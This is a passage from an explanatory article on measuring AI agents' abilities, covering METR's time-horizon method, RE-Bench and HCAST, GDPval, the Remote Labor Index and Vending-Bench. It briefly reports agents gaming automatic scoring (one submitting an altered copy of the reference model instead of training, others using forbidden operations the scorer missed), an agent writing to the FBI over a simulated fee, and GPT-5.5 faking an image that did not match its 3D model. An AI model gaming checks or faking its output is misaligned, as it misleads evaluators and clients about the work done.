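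| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal representations of words are in the wrong order | Prediction error on web text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best model size and training length for a large run, using only runs at least 50 times smaller | Prediction error with the chosen settings, plus the error in forecasting it |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without standard operations such as division | Prediction error on web text |
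| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a good chatbot | Share of comparisons won, with another model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Build a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

To compare results across the environments, METR converts them to a common scale on which the starting solution scores zero and METR's reference solution scores one. A participant who beats the reference scores above one.

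The human participants were professionals from the same pool that METR used for its other tests, with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They had eight hours to get the best score they could. They could use AI tools, so their scores may overstate what people can do without them.

METR gave people and agents the same amount of time. Parikh says an equal budget in money would have been harder to set up, because human labour costs much more than agent labour and METR would have had to vary spending on labour and computing separately.

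The best agents scored four times as high as the human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours, Stanford HAI reports. By eight hours the experts were already ahead, and leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human results, according to The Cognitive Revolution. People spent much of the first two hours learning the problem and then kept improving, while agents made progress almost at once but later tended to get stuck in loops.

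The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is less impressive than it sounds, because people had barely improved on the starting solution by then, and almost any progress looks large when divided by a number near zero. The 32-hour result also needs care. Each person worked for at most eight hours, so the result is the best of several separate attempts. METR gave agents longer budgets in a similar way, by running them several times and keeping the best result. This is fair when a program can measure which attempt is best, but in many research jobs no program can. The reversal is still good evidence that the agents of 2024 gained less than people from extra time, but it provides little evidence about the far more capable agents of 2026.

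Automatic scoring also gave agents an opportunity to cheat. One agent that had to speed up a fine-tuning script skipped the training and handed in an altered copy of the finished reference model. In the text-prediction task, agents sometimes used forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the scoring program couldn't detect, although Kwa and colleagues say this did not meaningfully affect their results.

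### HCAST: timing people on ordinary jobs

RE-Bench covers one profession, and all of its tasks last eight hours. METR's other suite, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), covers a much wider range. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning and take people between one minute and 30 hours. In a one-minute task, the agent has to look up a fact on Wikipedia. In a nine-minute task, it has to fix the input files for a molecular simulation. In a task that takes about an hour, it has to work out from examples how one data format turns into another, then write a program to do the conversion. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

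METR wanted realistic tasks that someone with a few years' experience could do, rather than the hardest tasks possible, and it kept most of them private to limit contamination. Each task has written instructions, any files needed and a program that scores the result. The tasks are tidier than most real work because a program has to grade them. None involves interacting with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake.

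METR's contractors attempted the tasks in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Of about 460 attempts, 286 were usable successes. For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person took one hour and another took four, for example, the task counts as two hours. METR had to estimate the times for 21 tasks itself.

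These times let METR measure a task's difficulty by how long it took people, which became the basis of its "time horizon" in March 2025. Most of the tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains.

The recorded times may be too short for long tasks and too long for short ones. METR left out failed attempts, partly because its bonuses encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to a task that paid better. On the longer tasks, more than half the attempts often failed, so the recorded times reflect only the people who finished. For the short tasks, METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task recorded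 as taking ten minutes may therefore involve less than three minutes of actual work.

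## March 2025: human working time becomes the unit

In March 2025 METR used the time people take to complete tasks as a scale for measuring AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length here means how long skilled people take to complete the task.

In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher who had also worked on GPQA, says METR wanted a single vertical axis on which to plot models from 2017 to 2025. No single benchmark stays useful long enough to cover that period, so anyone comparing the earliest and latest models had to estimate informally how much harder the later tests were.

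The idea of using time for that axis was older. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts who are given time *t* on most cognitive tasks. Ngo judged that the systems of the day were 1-second AGIs, were close to being 1-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. METR's definition is much weaker, because a model with a one-hour horizon has to succeed only half the time, on METR's own tasks that took the people METR timed about an hour.

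### The tasks and the runs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, the seven from RE-Bench and 66 new ones called software atomic actions (SWAA). Kwa and colleagues changed "Long Tasks" in the title to "Long Software Tasks", which describes the suite better, when they published the paper at the NeurIPS conference.

According to Rein, the first version of METR's graph, from December 2024, covered only that year's models. The researchers then wondered whether the trend went further back, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail any task that takes a person more than a minute, and HCAST has nothing shorter. So they wrote new tasks, each a single step of software work that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model sees four file names and picks the file most likely to contain a password (credentials.txt). Others ask for one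 missing word of code or a piece of arithmetic. The researchers did not look at any model's answers until they had finished writing the tasks, so they couldn't choose questions to suit the trend they hoped to find.

METR's own staff did these short tasks in a web app that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions. The set-up for longer tasks adds a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is longer than a two-second question itself takes. Across all three sources, METR used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

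Each agent then tried each task about eight times, with the same tools the people had. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure, with no partial credit. On tasks with a graded score, the agent had to reach the target METR had set for people. On RE-Bench, for example, it had to match the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

Some tasks are close variants of one another, such as making a small crossword and a larger one. METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so four variants together count as two tasks.

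### One curve per model

For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time:

$$p = \mathrm{logistic}\big(b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \mathrm{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *b* that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

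For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, which is about the average on METR's tasks. A 24-minute task is a fifth as long as the horizon, so the difference in logarithms is log₂ 5, or 2.32, and the predicted success rate is logistic(0.6 × 2.32), or 80%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 24 minutes. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the 50% horizon, so the difference is −2 and the predicted success rate is logistic(−1.2), or 23%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by *e*^0.6, or about 1.8.

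The curve is quite flat. This model would fail one 24-minute task in five and still finish nearly a quarter of tasks that take a working day. Reading the curve at 99% gives a horizon of 36 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, estimates in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

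Even the 80% figure is less independent than it looks, because the curve has only two adjustable parameters and its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. A model that improves at very hard tasks may end up with a flatter curve, and therefore a shorter 80% horizon, even though it hasn't become worse at any task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve but says there are too few tasks to fit one.

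METR adapted its method from item response theory, which estimates both the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items from test results. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, and estimates only the model's ability. This gives ability in minutes of human working time, and adding a new model to the comparison doesn't change the other models' scores.

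Using human time as the unit requires assuming that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. In the original data, a task's average success rate across models had a very strong negative correlation (−0.91) with the logarithm of its human time. Some of that probably comes from the contrast between SWAA, which most models from GPT-3.5 on almost always pass, and the other tasks, since success rates drop abruptly where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) later found that difficulty for models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

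### The original results

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which together imply a slope of 0.7. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that announced the work, adds that models at the time almost always completed tasks under four minutes long and succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks longer than about four hours.

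METR then plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. By this fit, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, and the 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. As a rough check, going from two seconds to 59 minutes takes about 11 doublings, which over six years is one every six or seven months.

To test how much the result depended on the choice of tasks, the researchers resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and repeated the calculation. In 95% of the resamples, the doubling time fell between 171 and 249 days. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, but their errors are correlated. A sample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon and leaves the slope of the line about the same. Kwa says it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or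 three seconds. He regards the slope as the paper's main result and still stands by it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger task suite for the newer models, again gives a long-run doubling time of about seven months.

It was harder to tell whether progress had sped up. The first version of the paper estimated a doubling time of 104 days for models released in 2024, based on about half a dozen models. In the revised version, Kwa and colleagues added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. The long-run doubling time barely changed, from 212 to 207 days, but the figure for 2024 models rose from 104 to 143 days. An estimate that changes this much between versions is not good evidence of acceleration, but later data do support it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% increase in the growth rate of METR's measure, starting in October 2024.

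To understand why the horizons were growing, METR staff also read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an o1 agent. In 12 of its runs, the GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that didn't work, while the o1 agent did this in two. The o1 agent more often gave up or submitted its answer too soon (16 runs against 8), although its failures were on harder tasks. The newer models also used tools more competently. Money was not yet a constraint, as more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a Google software engineer would have earned in the time a person needs for the task.

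### Checks against other tasks

METR's tasks are tidy, and METR chose them, so the trend might have been peculiar to them. The researchers repeated the calculation on SWE-bench Verified, with the time estimates that OpenAI's developers had given for each problem. Horizons on these problems also grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days. The revised paper gives both horizons for six models:

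| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rises about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. METR attributes the difference to SWE-bench Verified's time estimates, which assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors tried four problems that developers had estimated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. METR had counted such problems as 3.9 minutes long. Two problems estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours each, close to the two hours METR had assumed. If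 short problems take eight times as long as estimated and long ones don't, the weaker models' horizons on SWE-bench Verified are far too low and the trend is too steep.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only six problems. Contamination may also have helped the newer models. The comparison supports steady exponential growth in a second set of tasks but provides little evidence about the growth rate.

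A smaller test used five real issues from METR's code repository, all too recent for any model to have seen in training. The researchers gave them to three models and to outside contractors, and the repository's maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates roughly matched what METR's curves predict from the contractors' times, and were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. One of the easiest issues for the maintainers was adding simple comments to ten files, which took them under five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. An hour on METR's scale therefore means an hour of work for a competent person who is new to the project and may spend most of that time learning what a regular employee already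 knows.

The researchers also tried to measure how far their tasks differ from ordinary work. They listed 16 features that make a job "messy", such as a changing environment, a limited resource that the agent can waste, or no way to check the answer while working, and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each feature it had. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among HCAST tasks of similar length, each extra point lowered the success rate by roughly 8%. But models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the less messy half. On tasks of under an hour, the success rate in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

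That finding is reassuring about the trend, but only within the range of messiness that METR tested. Even the messier half of its tasks is much tidier than most jobs, and Rein mentions a colleague who wouldn't call any of them messy, because each comes with instructions and is scored automatically. People also find it hard to predict which kinds of messiness will make a task harder for a model. In one experiment, METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and made the question vaguer about where to look. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, failed to find them because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. When the question didn't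 name the report, o1 searched more widely.

### Common misreadings

The graph became famous, and METR has since put much effort into explaining what it doesn't mean. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes METR staff member Sydney Von Arx as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" in several ways.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The most common mistake is to read it as the time an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that runs all night may be doing something that would take a person 20 minutes. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. The long tasks METR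 has in mind are jobs like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and an agent's results on any one task can be more consistent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every day may therefore see it succeed almost always or almost never.

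A horizon of eight hours would not mean that a model can do any job made up of eight-hour days. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over months, and results that no program can score. Some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

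A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model matches a person who has an hour. METR used the same method to calculate a horizon for its own contractors and got about an hour and a half, although they were paid for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low, since its bonuses gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks, and it doesn't treat the human and model horizons as comparable.

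The figures are much less precise than they look. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The main reason is the small number of long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that the choice of tasks matters more than any choice in the analysis. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable, because the same tasks raise or lower both estimates, but a gap of 10% or 20% is not meaningful.

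### Horizons outside software

The original paper could not show whether anything similar was happening outside software and AI research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks without running new experiments. Where results for single tasks or difficulty levels were public, METR fitted both the horizon *h* and the slope *b*. Where only an overall percentage was available, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that percentage. It also accounted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

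Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming problems, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks fell in the middle of this group. On the computer-use tests OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld's builders had found them in 75% of the failures they examined. Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon around every 20 months.

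Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives examples of such gaps. People complete about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, in a median time of under two minutes. The best systems in 2025 completed only a little over 40%, even though the best models had horizons of more than an hour on METR's suite. By contrast, models could already find information within seconds in texts that most people would need days to read.

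A time horizon was not meaningful for some tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because questions about long videos aren't necessarily hard. On SWE-Lancer, the price of a freelance job had no significant relation to whether o1 could do it, and Kwa still doesn't know why. On GPQA Diamond, human time predicted the results of weaker models but not those of the best models as they saturated the test, and converting scores into minutes does not make a saturated benchmark informative again.

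The human times in this study are much rougher than the original ones. For the MATH problems, Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used the times similar problems had taken him when preparing for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. *BRIDGE* (2026), which presents a way to predict human times from model results, objects that rules of thumb like these become fragile as benchmarks grow more varied. Errors of this size could easily double or halve a horizon but can't account for a gap of 40 to 100 times, so the finding that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work is much more reliable than any single figure in the study.

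### Why hours should outlast percentages

Unlike a percentage, a scale in hours has no upper limit. When models can complete two-hour tasks, evaluators can add ten-hour tasks and keep the same scale. METR had already extended the scale downward by adding two-second tasks for GPT-2. In principle, the scale would end only with a system that had an infinite horizon because it could complete tasks of any length at the stated success rate.

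The scale is also robust to large errors. If the measured horizons were all too long or all too short by a factor of ten, the trend line would shift by 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the date at which models reach any given task length would change by about two years, but the growth rate would stay the same.

METR had another reason to expect that length would keep mattering. By 2025, models could answer science questions that most people can't, but they still did badly at simple errands. METR thought they had more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that time leaves out an obvious kind of difficulty, the expertise a task requires. Multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how to solve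 the equation. Rein replied that this was deliberate. Other benchmarks already measured expertise, and METR wanted to set it aside and get closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires, which is harder to count than minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent may have the same chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by the agent's horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 87% of 24-minute tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 80% and 23% in the worked example above. METR's fitted curves are flatter than this, so a constant rate of mistakes can't fully explain the results, but it would explain why longer tasks are harder even when every step is easy.

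The scale has no upper limit, but measuring long horizons requires long tasks. To measure a 20-hour horizon, evaluators need many tasks of about that length, including some the model completes and some it doesn't, and skilled people to spend 20 hours on each. Most of the longest tasks in METR's suite never had a successful timed attempt, so their lengths are estimates. By January 2026, Kwa was worried about the shortage of tasks longer than two hours, and METR now warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

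## 2025: samples of paid work as tests

METR chose its own tasks, most of them in software, but in 2025 other groups began building tests from work that clients or employers had already paid for. Such work comes with a price, a finished product and an estimate of the hours it took, so evaluators can compare a model's output with the professional's. The groups disagreed about what should count as success. In autumn 2025, results from one test suggested that AI had nearly caught up with professionals, while results from another suggested that it could do almost none of their work.

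### Programming jobs scored in dollars

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer appeared in early 2025. It contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelancing marketplace Upwork, with total payouts of $1 million, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). A model's score is the total payout for the jobs it completes. Frontier models failed most of the jobs at launch. OpenAI reported two figures for GPT-4.1, $176,000 and 35.1%. If the percentage is a share of the money on offer, the model was tested on jobs worth about $500,000, or about half of the benchmark by value.

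A dollar score gives one $5,000 job as much weight as fifty $100 jobs. This makes sense for someone who wants to know how much paid work a model can do, but price is a poor guide to difficulty, as METR found with o1. GPT-4.1 also could not have earned $176,000 as a freelancer, because clients paid those prices to people and would pay much less if a model could do the same work cheaply.

### How GDPval compares models with professionals

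OpenAI's next test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covered a much wider range of work. It drew on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, on the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

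Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a client's quote from a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the main results come from these.

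Another professional from the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and the files, then ranking two or more finished products without being told who made them. One comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

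The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

A win-or-tie rate counts ties in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders compared two equally good professionals and called a fraction *t* of the comparisons ties, each would have a win-or-tie rate of (1 + *t*)/2. With ties in 14% of comparisons, that is 57%.

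Nor does the rate show how much work a model could take over. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time saved when a professional lets a model try a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

For GPT-5, the model's working time *M* is about 4.5 minutes, the review time *R* is 109 minutes, the model's win rate *w* is 39%, and the time *H* that the professional would need alone is 404 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%, even though GPT-5 produces its version 90 times as fast as the professional. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been quicker working alone.

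This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every losing product as useless. When other experts looked at GPT-5's losing products, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and 23% as better than the professional's after all. Nearly half were usable but weaker. But the estimate also ignores the damage from catastrophic mistakes, and about 3% of the losing products were rated catastrophic.

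By February 2026 the top GDPval score was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. GPT-5.2 Pro reached it by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. That total is well above the 57% expected of an equally good professional. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the measure has no upper limit, because evaluators can replace the human work with the output of ever stronger models. But the score would then no longer show how a model compares with a professional. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article of October 2026. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, features other tests, such as Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench.

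### What the Remote Labor Index counts as success

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a test from whole freelance projects, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 Upwork freelancers and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They kept 240 projects, including some from outside Upwork. Each has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

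Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. A project counts as automated if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

The best agent at launch, a commercial product called Manus, automated six of the projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Across all the agents, evaluators judged 45.6% of submissions to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, and found corrupted files in 17.6%. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

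In the newest results, from July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals, but they can be calculated with the standard formula. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is five projects, which could easily be due to chance.

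Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5%. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, one hour to finish. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their work before they submitted it. Their budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. These changes make the new scores a better measure of what the models can do, but they also make it harder to tell how fast the models improved.

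### Why the two tests disagreed

In autumn 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and automated 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects, so the contrast between the two results can't come from a difference between models.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote, based on their own work | Mostly projects that clients had bought from freelancers |
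| Median human time | 5 hours (published tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Usual product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| What counts as success | A professional judges it better than the human's work or as good | Most evaluators judge it as good as the human's work and acceptable to a client |

The standard of acceptance is the most obvious difference between the two tests, but it probably explains little of the contrast in scores. GDPval is stricter in one respect, because a usable document loses if the professional's is better. If every usable document counted as a success, GPT-5 would have scored roughly 80% on GDPval, and the contrast would be even larger. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also know which product is the professional's, which could prejudice them against the agent, although even an unprejudiced evaluator would reject a corrupted file.

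Length seems a more promising explanation for GDPval, where win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, but not for the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on that test stayed flat or rose slightly for projects that had taken a person more hours, so length alone evidently does not make its projects harder.

It probably matters more that the projects are complete. A client who orders a model and five animations won't accept the model and only four animations. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time.

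The best-supported explanation is the kind of work. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had to inspect each product in a web viewer, which favoured visual and audio projects. Agents' few successes included written reports, data visualisations made with code, logos and sound effects, all of which 2025 models already did well. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when this meant inspecting a building design or playing a game. The original set-up made things worse because it included little relevant software, but Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the developers improved the set-up.

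Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also mentions context as a reason for the disagreement. That explanation is less convincing because both tests supply all the information the job requires. The GDPval scores of 2025 are therefore a reasonable guide to how well models produced office documents from full instructions, and the Remote Labor Index is a better guide to commissioned media work. Neither percentage estimates how much remote work AI could do.

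### A simulated business

Both tests end when the agent hands in its work, so they can't show how an agent deals with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers by email, orders products, sets prices and restocks the machine, and its score is its net worth at the end. Each step is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages.

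Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually after a small misunderstanding. For example, an agent would try to restock the machine on the morning of a delivery, before the goods had arrived, instead of checking again later as a person would. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily fee was still charged to its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime.

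Full memory doesn't seem to be why sales stopped. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history, but Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after it reached that limit. Across nine models, the day the memory filled up barely correlated with the day sales stopped. Agents with a larger memory did worse, although Backlund and Petersson tested this on only one model.

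The most important result is the variation between runs. Sonnet made more than the human on average, but in some runs it left the machine empty and wrote to the FBI. The averages are rough because each model had only five runs, and the profits depend on a simulation in which GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies and helps set customer demand.

Vending-Bench tested models from early 2025, but newer agents also have trouble with this kind of work. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a harder simulation in which an agent manages a network of machines and pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple set of inventory rules.

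### Objections to paid-work tests

In most jobs, working out what needs doing is part of the work, but these tests specify it in advance. Patwardhan and colleagues accept this objection and tried to measure how much it matters by shortening the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to figure out the missing context. The researchers say they are working on more interactive tasks. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, but self-contained briefs are more realistic for freelance work than for an office job.

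Another objection is that graders disagree. On GDPval, two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time. This matters less for an average over 220 tasks than for any single result, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every product failed, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the products at random would agree about 95% of the time. The high figure is therefore no evidence that evaluators agree on borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

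Automated graders can't yet replace human evaluators. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them. The Center for AI Safety calibrated its grader for the Remote Labor Index on older models. That grader then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its actual 3D model. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are still bad at.

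The choice of occupations is also open to dispute. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to select tasks by their share of GDP, because they expect AI revenue to come first from a few fields such as chip design and finance. The best model scores 12% on their test of those fields. Their approach suits investors, but studying how AI will affect ordinary office workers requires a test closer to GDPval.

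The most serious objection is that success on separate tasks does not show that an agent can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with perfect scores on these tests would mostly change how people work, shifting their time from carrying out tasks to delegating them and checking the results. Mazeika and colleagues concede that an agent could automate every project in their test and still do worse than people at work the test leaves out, such as tutoring or managing a team. They add that an AI able to automate all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs. That may be true, but an agent that scores 15.8% is too far from automating all remote work for anyone to test the claim.

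Patwardhan and colleagues argue that statistics on AI use and economic growth may take years to reflect a new ability, whereas a test can detect it at once. This is a good reason to run such tests, but a high score doesn't predict automation. Epoch AI has since tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, where the models have to gather the context themselves. The leading models scored 65% on average in October 2026, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in a later round, including those two, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

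## Is human time a sound scale?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each gave GPT-5 a percentage, but there is no way to convert one into the other. A scale that works across tests needs a unit that is independent of any one test. METR uses the time people take to complete a task. Epoch AI's rival scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has no outside unit and relies only on the pattern of models' scores across many benchmarks. Both scales adapt the same method from educational testing.

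### Item response theory

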